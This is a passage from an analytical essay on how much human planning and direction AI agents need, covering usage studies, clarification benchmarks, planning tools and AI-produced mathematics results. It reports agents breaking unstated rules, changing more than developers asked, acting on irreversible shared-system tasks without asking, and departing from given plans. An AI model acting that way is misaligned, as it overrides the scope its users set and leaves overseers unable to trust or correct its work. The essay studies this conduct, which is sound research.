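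The link between expertise and success may also come partly from how the two were measured. The model rated people as more expert if they framed their directions precisely, asked Claude to verify the right things, and corrected Claude more than it corrected them. Someone who asks Claude to run tests is therefore likely to be rated as more expert, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed for a verified success. A novice whose program works equally well but who doesn't think to test it misses out on both the higher rating and the verified success. This overlap can't explain the whole gap, because novices still trail by about 15 percentage points on partial success, which doesn't require such evidence.

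A session that goes badly may also make the person look less expert, since Claude will have more to correct. Rating people only on their first message would remove much of this problem, because they write it before anything in the session has gone wrong.

Occupation is a cleaner comparison, though the model inferred that too. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. They may be good at delegating, or, as Anthropic points out, they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

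Anthropic suggests watching whether experts' advantage shrinks, which would mean that models had begun to supply the judgment experts now bring. The gap between occupations stayed at about five points over the seven months, even as both groups improved. This gives no sign that experts' advantage is shrinking, but it is a weak test because someone can be an expert at a task without having a software job.

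### Decisions people made without needing to

Even a perfect count of who made each decision wouldn't show which decisions a person had to make. Suppose the clinic's owner specifies seven of the ten decisions about her booking system, including that patients pick a date from a calendar and that the page works on a phone. On Anthropic's measure, she has done 70% of the planning. But the agent could have guessed six of the ten by itself, so she needed to specify only four. If she had specified only those four, her share would have been 40%, with the same agent and the same result.

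The count can also err by giving Claude too much credit. If she says nothing about cancellations and Claude adds the standard fee, Claude is credited with a decision that she should have made. She may even thank Claude, and the session would then be classed as a verified success.

An experiment could measure how much of the planning people do is necessary. Researchers could take finished projects, remove the person's instructions one at a time, and have the agent redo the work. If the person accepts the new version as readily as the old, the instruction was unnecessary. Researchers can't learn this from logs of ordinary sessions, which contain only the version in which the person gave the instruction.

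### Longer runs and fewer approvals

In the February study, Anthropic argues that people give Claude less independence than it could handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth. If it had depended only on the models' abilities, it should have jumped when new models appeared. Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, while the software around the model improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were arriving.

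Anthropic also notes that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of test tasks that take a person nearly five hours. An agent may finish such a task much sooner than a person, so this doesn't mean people should have let it run for five hours.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Users who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong, which is seldom necessary if they approve each action first. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

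Approving an agent's actions is different from planning its work. The clinic's owner could turn off every permission request and still decide each rule of the booking system, so the rise in automatic approval is little evidence of who does the planning.

Interruptions are more informative. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which clearly counts as direction. Only 5% of interruptions came from people changing their requirements partway through. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rao and Brooks's argument that people discover what they want during the work, because a person who changes their mind can usually wait until Claude finishes its turn, and then no interruption is recorded.

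Claude also stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. The first two columns of the table below give Anthropic's figures for the most common reasons it stops, and the third is an inference from them.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Would it still stop if it knew what the person wanted? |
|---|---|---|
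| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Usually not |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Yes, if only the person could get them |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | No |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | Yes |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | It depends on what the person allows |

Vague requests and choices between approaches make up 48% of the stops, so an agent that guessed better might avoid nearly half of them. Most of the others involve access, information or permission, which people can often arrange in advance without planning the project in more detail. These shares depend partly on how Anthropic designed the product. It trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and features such as plan mode also affect how often it stops.

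The pattern is different for agents that companies build themselves on Claude, where Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less work for people. At these rates, a complex task with ten times as many actions as a simple one would have nearly eight times as many involving a person.

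### Planning together with the agent

Session records don't show why people plan as they do, so several research groups have asked developers or watched them work. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they used agents on their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent.

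The researchers compared the diagrams with an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor first makes a plan and then translates it into commands for the machine. For the developers, these had largely become one step, because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. One developer said "the planning itself was the teaching." After the agent finished, the developers checked the result and either told the agent what to change or fixed it themselves. Some also saved what they had learned in a file for next time.

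Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, with nearly 13,000 comments. Many developers said they put more effort into the plan so they could leave the agent alone afterward. They listed what the agent must not do as well as what it should do, or named the only files it was allowed to change. Others had two models write competing plans and combine the best parts, or had one model criticise the other's plan until the two agreed.

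Some had the agent interview them about a feature. They outlined it, told the agent to question them hard, and answered until it had no more questions. This helps with Brooks's problem that clients don't know which questions they will have to answer, because the agent comes up with them. The clinic's owner might never think to mention who gets a slot that opens up, but she can answer when the agent asks. However, an interview can't settle questions that arise only after she has seen the system. One developer in the study said that a plan can't capture all of their intent, and saw the gaps only when reviewing the finished work.

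Park and colleagues describe developers as concentrating their effort in planning, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent on it. In the first 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents, including 366 about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning. These counts don't measure effort either, since people may write most about whatever annoys them, but they provide no evidence that planning takes more effort than review.

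The observed sessions also began after some planning was done, because each developer had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal. The study didn't test whether better plans lead to fewer corrections, though developers on Reddit said they do. One claimed that a good enough plan let the agent finish in a single pass.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, explain why such plans are hard to write. They interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the agents it describes are now well over a year old.

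The developers drafted plans with the agent and divided big jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They struggled most with judging how much detail to give. One imagined telling an agent about a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might add T to the route, when the person wanted a setting for how long the break should last. Another kept telling agents to use Python even where it seemed obvious. A third compared a good prompt to a story that has to be coherent, and said it was hard to write one in the 15 seconds people usually spend.

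When an agent kept misunderstanding what one developer wanted during planning, the developer would give up and write the crucial piece of code by hand. That specification was code, as Gonzalez would expect, but only for the part the developer couldn't explain in words.

Some of these difficulties will last longer than others. A better agent will use Python without being told, and it may ask about the length of the break. It can help much less with the story, because the person has to work out what they want before they can tell it in order.

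### Work that developers keep for themselves

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who already used coding agents and asked when they choose not to use one at all. They ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 responses they received, including duplicates, rushed answers and answers written by bots. Half of the remaining respondents used agents every day.

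The most common reason people gave for not delegating a task was that doing it themselves would be faster or easier (59%). About half (51%) wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% kept a task when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work.

Liang's model predicts that last group, because delegation isn't worthwhile when explaining, checking and correcting take more effort than working alone. Although 38% of developers sometimes keep a task for this reason, nobody counted the tasks, and some may be tiny. In the discussions that Park and colleagues read, one developer made small edits by hand because typing the request would have taken longer. A more capable agent wouldn't change that unless it noticed the problem before anyone mentioned it.

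The 51% who wanted to understand or practise would lose something by delegating even if the agent did the job perfectly and needed no explanation. Better agents could make this reason for not delegating more common, if people get fewer chances to practise during the rest of their work.

Developers were also more reluctant to hand over planning than any of the other ten activities in the survey. 34% gave agents a lot of independence in planning, compared with 53% in testing. Still, 13% let the agent plan entirely by itself.

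Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities accounted for 2%. This may mean that the nature of the work does not determine how much direction an agent needs, although "planning" and "testing" are broad labels, and the 70% of variation that neither factor explains could include differences between one planning task and another. Two developers with similar work may direct their agents very differently, which is another reason not to treat the average human share as a measure of how much direction agents need.

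Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood what they wanted. Sixty-five percent did so because it misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% had stopped an agent that was changing more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. One respondent wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions."

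Wu and colleagues also asked separately about approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people can review an agent's code strictly and still be relaxed about permissions. But developers who gave agents more freedom in planning also approved all seven types of action more readily, including reading passwords and other sensitive files.

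Most of the developers (83%) said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and the most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Someone can spend fewer hours on a project but find those hours more tiring, so a fall in working time may overstate how much easier the work has become. These figures are self-reported, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged even their own speed.

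### Plans that people approve without reading

An agent can write a detailed plan in a minute or two, and the developer then has to read it. In *WAYPOINT* (November 2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten people who work with software about how they read these plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or moved straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later read the code line by line. Another skipped a section when reading it would have saved half an hour of trouble after the software went live.

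When a person approves Claude's plan without reading it, it is harder to say who did the planning, because the person has accepted responsibility for decisions that Claude made. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but the other 61% include some that nobody read, so the rejection rate may understate how much correction agents need.

Reading a plan closely doesn't always help, because the plan can rest on unstated assumptions. One person described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had recorded deep in its own documentation. Another said that some restrictions were known only to a colleague and weren't written down.

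Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, to make such assumptions easier to find. It divides the agent's plan into phases and lists the assumptions, decisions and tests of success. The developer can challenge an assumption, edit a phase or add a test, and each comment stays attached to the part it concerns. The agent then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until the developer approves it.

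Sixteen developers tried both Waypoint and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, in varying order. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to check it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the agent's plan, but they took longer.

So a better planning tool increased the effort people put into each plan. Whether that saves work overall depends on the mistakes it prevents, and feeling in control isn't evidence that it prevents enough of them. If the tool added ten minutes to every plan and a typical oversight wasted half an hour, as it did for the person who skipped a section, the tool would have to prevent one oversight in every three plans to break even.

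Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 attempts by programming agents, in which suitable plans helped agents fix problems but poor ones left them worse off than having no plan. This may partly explain why Runpod found no gain in accuracy from plan mode. In the same analysis, agents often departed from the plans they were given. Yet several of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged an agent's work by how good its plan looked, assuming the agent had followed it.

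## What happens when instructions leave things out

Several research groups have tested which instructions agents need by deleting details from the instructions for tasks that agents can already do, then running the tasks again. If an agent succeeds only after asking a question, the person has to supply the answer but doesn't have to think of the question.

### How much agents lose, and how much they recover by asking

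*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether coding agents ask for missing information. One model shortened 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages, and another played the user, answering the agents' questions from the full reports. When the instructions required agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full reports. When a neutral note said it could ask, it asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that questions were critical. Both models are now well over a year old.

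In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on longer tasks. They deleted one or two details from each task, such as which dataset to use or what counts as a "top" customer. The table gives results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use outside tools. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Details deleted | Details deleted, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
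|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary instructions. Pu and colleagues looked for details that seemed important and hard to guess, then chose their 100 tasks so that the agents had always failed half of them without the missing detail. Deleting sentences at random would probably have caused a smaller drop.

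Three of the four models regained more than half of what they had lost by asking the user questions. But a model simulated the user, and it was unusually helpful because it had access to the deleted text. A real person may be busy or may not have decided what they want yet.

Agents can also find some missing details by looking through the code. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of attempts and solved 79% of the tasks with details missing, compared with 96% of the original tasks. Being allowed to ask didn't raise its score. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, so the code evidently didn't contain everything an agent needed.

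The results also bear on Liang's assumption that decisions are roughly independent. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with one detail missing. If a second deletion cut the success rate by the same proportion, GPT-5.2 would have solved about 20% of the tasks with two missing, but it solved 40%. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different tasks. When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, it did better with two details missing (77%) than with one (68%), perhaps because a bigger gap is easier to notice.

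### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of omission using seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version had complete instructions, and the others made the goal, the context or the rules either vague or absent. Context includes details such as which data to use and how to submit the result, while rules say what the agent may open or change. The study tested five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with 20,160 runs in total.

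With complete instructions, agents finished the task without breaking a rule in 76.5% of runs. The table shows the results for the other six versions.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
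| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents scored low when the goal was missing partly because nobody answered their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as having failed. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues replaced each run containing a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. That raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every question would have gotten the agent all the information it needed.

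For missing rules, the same correction raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%. An answer would have helped just as much, but agents hardly ever asked. An agent can tell when its goal is missing, but it can finish a job without detecting that a rule is missing, like the booking system that charges a long-standing patient the standard cancellation fee.

In nearly 3,000 runs with the rules missing, no agent both finished the task and happened to follow the rules. This doesn't show that the agents were careless. In one task, the complete version labelled two items as private or secret, while a version with vague rules presented them as useful for validation. Agents that opened them broke a rule they had no clear way of knowing, which is close to a pure case of what Liang means by novelty.

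OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but their average scores over the six incomplete versions ranked fourth and fifth. Crediting them for the questions they asked didn't change the order. So a model can be better at carrying out instructions without being better at coping with gaps in them. This supports Liang's decision to let the two abilities vary separately, although a comparison of five models at one time can't show how either ability changes.

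How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with about 10% in the other three. Training can also raise the rate. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to seek clarification, which asked for it on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask about 84% of the time, which is still not reliable. When agents didn't ask in these experiments, it was partly because of how developers built them.

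An agent can ask many questions and still ask them poorly. Pu and colleagues used a model to check the agents' questions for faults. It found quality problems in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included questions, most often several questions packed into one, and it judged that GPT-5.2 had asked more than necessary in 38% of them. In the earlier study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

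### When only the method is missing

Agents do much better when a person states the goal but not how to reach it. Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks are mostly of this kind, and Claude's success rate on them rose by 50 points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

For the crashing training jobs, the missing information was in the computing cluster, so Claude could find the cause and test the fix without asking the engineer. An agent can't find out in the same way whether the clinic's owner wants new patients to phone first, because the booking system would run equally well if they could book online.

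The 76% figure is less certain than it looks, because another instance of Claude judged the sessions. If the engineer discovered a wrong assumption a week later, the transcript wouldn't show it. The judge may also share the agent's assumptions. If Claude adds a standard cancellation fee because most businesses have one, a second Claude may find the fee reasonable for the same reason. A Claude judge is more reliable on the crashing jobs, where a test result settles the matter, than on anything that depends on what the engineer wanted but didn't say.

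An engineer was also present in these sessions and may have supplied details that the judge might not have counted as corrections. The 50-point rise is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it is mainly evidence that people can stop explaining methods.

### When an agent should ask

Suppose a question takes the clinic's owner two minutes to read and answer, and a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to repair. If the agent has a 5% chance of guessing wrong, guessing costs three minutes on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 1%, guessing costs only 36 seconds, so it should guess. But if the repair would take 600 minutes, a 1% chance of error costs six minutes on average, and the agent should ask after all. In general, asking is worthwhile when

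p × R > Q

where p is the chance of a wrong guess, R is the cost of repairing it and Q is the cost of the question. The agent should therefore ask whenever p is above Q/R. For a two-minute question, that gives the following thresholds.

| Time to repair a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 3.3% |
| 600 minutes | 0.33% |
| 6,000 minutes (100 hours) | 0.033% |

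As agents become more capable, they make fewer mistakes, but people also give them bigger jobs, in which each mistake takes longer to repair. If mistakes become ten times rarer but take ten times longer to repair, the agent should ask about the same decisions as before. When a mistake would waste 100 hours, the agent should skip a two-minute question only if it thinks its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 3,000.

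When a mistake would waste a lot of work, a capable agent should therefore keep asking about decisions that a weaker agent could reasonably guess when less is at stake. Ten such questions would take 20 minutes to answer, on a job where a single mistake could waste 100 hours. The rule gives a reason to expect human effort to become a tiny fraction of the work without reaching zero.

Most of the time saved comes from knowing which questions to ask. The clinic's booking system involved 400 decisions. Suppose the agent has a seven-in-eight chance of getting each of the four unguessable ones wrong and a one-in-1,000 chance of getting any other wrong. Suppose also that each mistake takes 60 minutes to repair. If the agent asks nothing, repairs will take 234 minutes on average. If it asks about everything, the owner will spend 800 minutes answering. If it asks about the right four, she will spend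 eight minutes answering and an average of 24 minutes on repairs.

An agent can also make its wrong guesses easier to correct. If it stores the cancellation fee as a setting that the owner can change in a minute, guessing is less trouble than asking, provided she notices a wrong fee before a patient gets a bill.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version of the rule. The agent lists what the person might want, with a probability for each possibility, and works out how good its best action would be on average. It then imagines each answer to a question and works out how good its best action would be after hearing it. The average improvement is the value of the question:

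value of asking = average result after the answer − result of acting now

The agent asks only if it expects the answer to help enough to justify the trouble of asking. Even a very unsure agent has no reason to ask if it would do the same thing whatever the answer. The question must also address what the agent is unsure about. If the agent can't tell whether a clinic charges every patient for late cancellation or only new ones, asking "Do you charge for late cancellation?" wouldn't help, because the answer is yes in both cases.

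Dong and colleagues tried the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar approach achieved greater success with fewer questions. However, both methods rely on a model's own list of what the person might want. If that list omits the possibility that a file is private, the method will assign no value to asking about it. Agents failed in this situation in the tests with missing rules.

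### Whether agents take account of the stakes

According to the rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. For each job, they varied only the wording of the request, making 2,208 requests in all. Their agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

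The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread through a shared or live system and been impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

Agents often needed to ask what the person meant. When the request named the exact thing to change, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted had the intended effect and no other. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates, only 8.6% did. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the person meant. They did not consistently ask more often when the intention was vague. Ji and colleagues had turned off all requests for confirmation, so these results are for agents working alone.

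Agents respond more to the burden a question puts on the user, at least when told about it. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one set of 300 attempts that the user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. But the second message told the agent when to interrupt, so it may have just followed an instruction. Agents in neither study weighed the burden of asking against the consequences of not asking unprompted.

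Missing details also become harder to make up for as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the tasks from Pu and colleagues and supplied the missing detail at different points. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned a missing goal a tenth of the way through solved 78% of tasks within three attempts, almost as many as with full instructions (80%). If they learned it 30% of the way through, they solved 50%, and by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway through. Some of these averages cover only a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between goals and inputs.

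When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask questions during simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. People using Claude Code see it stop to ask fairly often, but an agent that asks about the goal halfway through has already done much of the work it will have to redo.

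Whether an agent should ask a question depends partly on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents and can answer only one question at a time. Each question delays the others, so an agent that could find its answer in old records may do better to look there first. An agent with other work to do can sometimes do better by asking early, because the person can answer while it continues. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulation assumed that every answer was correct and that the agents knew how likely a search was to succeed.

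### How people brief an AI and a colleague

People can avoid both questions and wrong guesses by saying more at the start. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied how much people think they need to say. They asked 16 professionals at one institution, all experienced AI users, to write two briefs for the same months-long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI agent. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

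The briefs for colleagues described a purpose and left room to explore, while those for the AI prescribed outputs, listed sources and set out when to stop and check in. Participants thought an AI would follow instructions literally and miss their intent, and one expected it to "just steamroll right ahead." A participant planning a home renovation told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments. He left this out of his brief for a human expert, saying that he wouldn't hire anyone who didn't know to go there.

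Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show how many of the extra words were necessary. Other evidence suggests that participants were partly right. An agent probably doesn't need to be told that a planning department exists, and the training-job case suggests that it often doesn't need a method either. But in the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents broke nearly every unstated rule, so it is worth listing what the AI must not touch.

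Participants had reasons to write longer briefs for the AI besides believing that it takes instructions literally. They kept the colleague's version short because human attention is scarce, and assumed that an AI could read any amount. They also expected a colleague to already know things about the team that the AI could learn only from the brief. The longer brief didn't take more time to write, since participants had the same 20 minutes for each version. They spent some of their effort on the shorter one condensing it.

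The rule for asking also applies to writing things down. Typing 171 extra words takes about four minutes at 40 words a minute, which is worth doing for even a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that takes 600 minutes to repair. Participants who expected agents to work for days therefore had good reason to say too much rather than too little, even if they underestimated what the agents could guess. The exception is an instruction that makes the result worse, for example by requiring one method when the agent would have found a better one. One participant seems to have worried about this, since he set strict daily check-ins for the AI but added that it should otherwise feel free to explore.

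## Problems that are already fully stated

Mathematicians wrote down their open problems long ago, along with what would count as a solution, so a person can give one to an AI agent in a sentence or two. In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of these problems with very little direction. People who brief an agent on a months-long project, by contrast, have to explain what they want because nobody has written it down before.

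### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000.

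By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and settled special cases of another 27%. One of the 372 is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. This version asks whether any method can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such method exists for solutions in whole numbers, but nobody had extended that result to fractions in the usual way. The model's 62-page proof takes a different approach.

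OpenAI's staff had been much more involved eight months earlier, when the company entered First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. Staff interacted with the models by hand, and OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten questions in February. It later judged that at least five were probably correct. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a "chaotic sprint" in which human prompting broke the challenge's rules, and reports that OpenAI now expected a simple prompting strategy to be enough.

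In August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more problems using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared the papers with the model's help. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI did report this for its October release, where more than nine in ten problems went unsolved.

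An estimate of human effort should include the failures, because somebody had to pose those problems too. OpenAI posed about 11 problems for every one on which the model made progress, and about 17 for every full solution. If choosing a problem and typing the prompt took five minutes, people would spend about 55 minutes per result, or about 85 minutes per full solution. If a program copied the problems from a list into a standard prompt, people would spend almost no time on each result.

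Some of the results may have needed more than this. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so some of the other prompts may have contained hints. One of the most important results also didn't come from the standard procedure. It was the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer from OpenAI's remark about the procedure that this proof used far more than three hours of computing. That is plausible, but people may also have steered the model more.

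More computing doesn't have to mean more human direction, because many agents can work from one question as easily as one agent can. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American* as reporting that OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars.

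### An algorithm that nobody helped to find

The clearest case of work without direction is Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding out whether any setting of a row of on-off switches meets every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each added switch doubles the work of trying them all. In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better. A clever algorithm might replace 2^n with, say, 2^(n/10), but some fixed fraction of n would always remain in the exponent.

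Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves the exponential time hypothesis false. The exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, the number of variables, as n grows. The algorithm also counts how many settings of the variables satisfy the formula, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day.

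"No human input" describes only the search for the algorithm. Somebody set the model to work on the problem, and Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude afterward to improve the presentation. The first version of OpenAI's write-up was "completely unreadable" and a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), which quotes the journal *Science*.

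The model had already finished before people spent those ten days on the proof, so they weren't directing it. They did the work because other people wanted to understand the proof. Even after the rewriting, people understand only some of it, according to the label on the web page for Anthropic's paper, which reads "Human understanding: some parts".

The algorithm also shows how much depends on wanting exactly what the question asks for. Its running time is about

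2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

up to constant factors in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n does shrink to zero, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constants ignored, it is still about two-thirds when n is 2^100, a number with 31 digits. A theorist who asked whether the hypothesis was true got a complete answer. A company that wanted to solve its scheduling problems faster would have got nothing useful from the same few words, and would have had to explain what sizes of problem it cared about.

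### What a proof checker leaves to people

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and that the other two relied on the same construction. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that OpenAI repaired within four days of the release.

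Papers that build on one another are harder to check, because a mistake in one can affect the others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other new results from the same release. But a computer can do much of this checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software confirms that each step follows from the ones before. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. For the other 58%, about 216 results, someone still had to read the argument.

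When a proof is written in Lean, a person still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one people wanted, because Lean can't check this. OpenAI's Lean proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, as Novaknown reports. The slower time also refutes the hypothesis, but somebody had to compare the two formulas to know that. For its own refutation, Anthropic used AI models to compare the Lean proof with the paper, and kept the file containing the theorem short so that a person could check it as well.

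Volunteers did some of the remaining work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand. Both Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers refer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo used Claude agents to check the step from one to the other.

The amount a person has to read this way doesn't depend on the length of the proof. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its theorem takes nine lines in Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone who knows the subject can read those nine lines in a few minutes.

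So for problems like these, the effort of explaining and checking can stay constant while the work grows, as Liang accepts. But the results count against Liang's prediction that AI would be mediocre at pushing the frontier of knowledge. The 3-SAT algorithm was as far beyond existing knowledge as anything in its field, and the problem left hardly anything to guess.

### Making code faster

Outside mathematics, people can get a similar effect by giving the agent a number to improve. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, Claude rewrites training code, runs it, times it and tries again, which Anthropic calls a miniature version of a research loop. Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in 11 months. Training that took an hour with the starting code would take 20 minutes after the earlier model's changes and about 70 seconds after the later model's.

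Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so nobody has to approve each change or suggest the next one. In METR's pilot study, by contrast, people worked alongside Claude for hours on a similar goal. Their help may have improved the results, but the study had no group in which Claude worked alone, so it can't show how much that help added.

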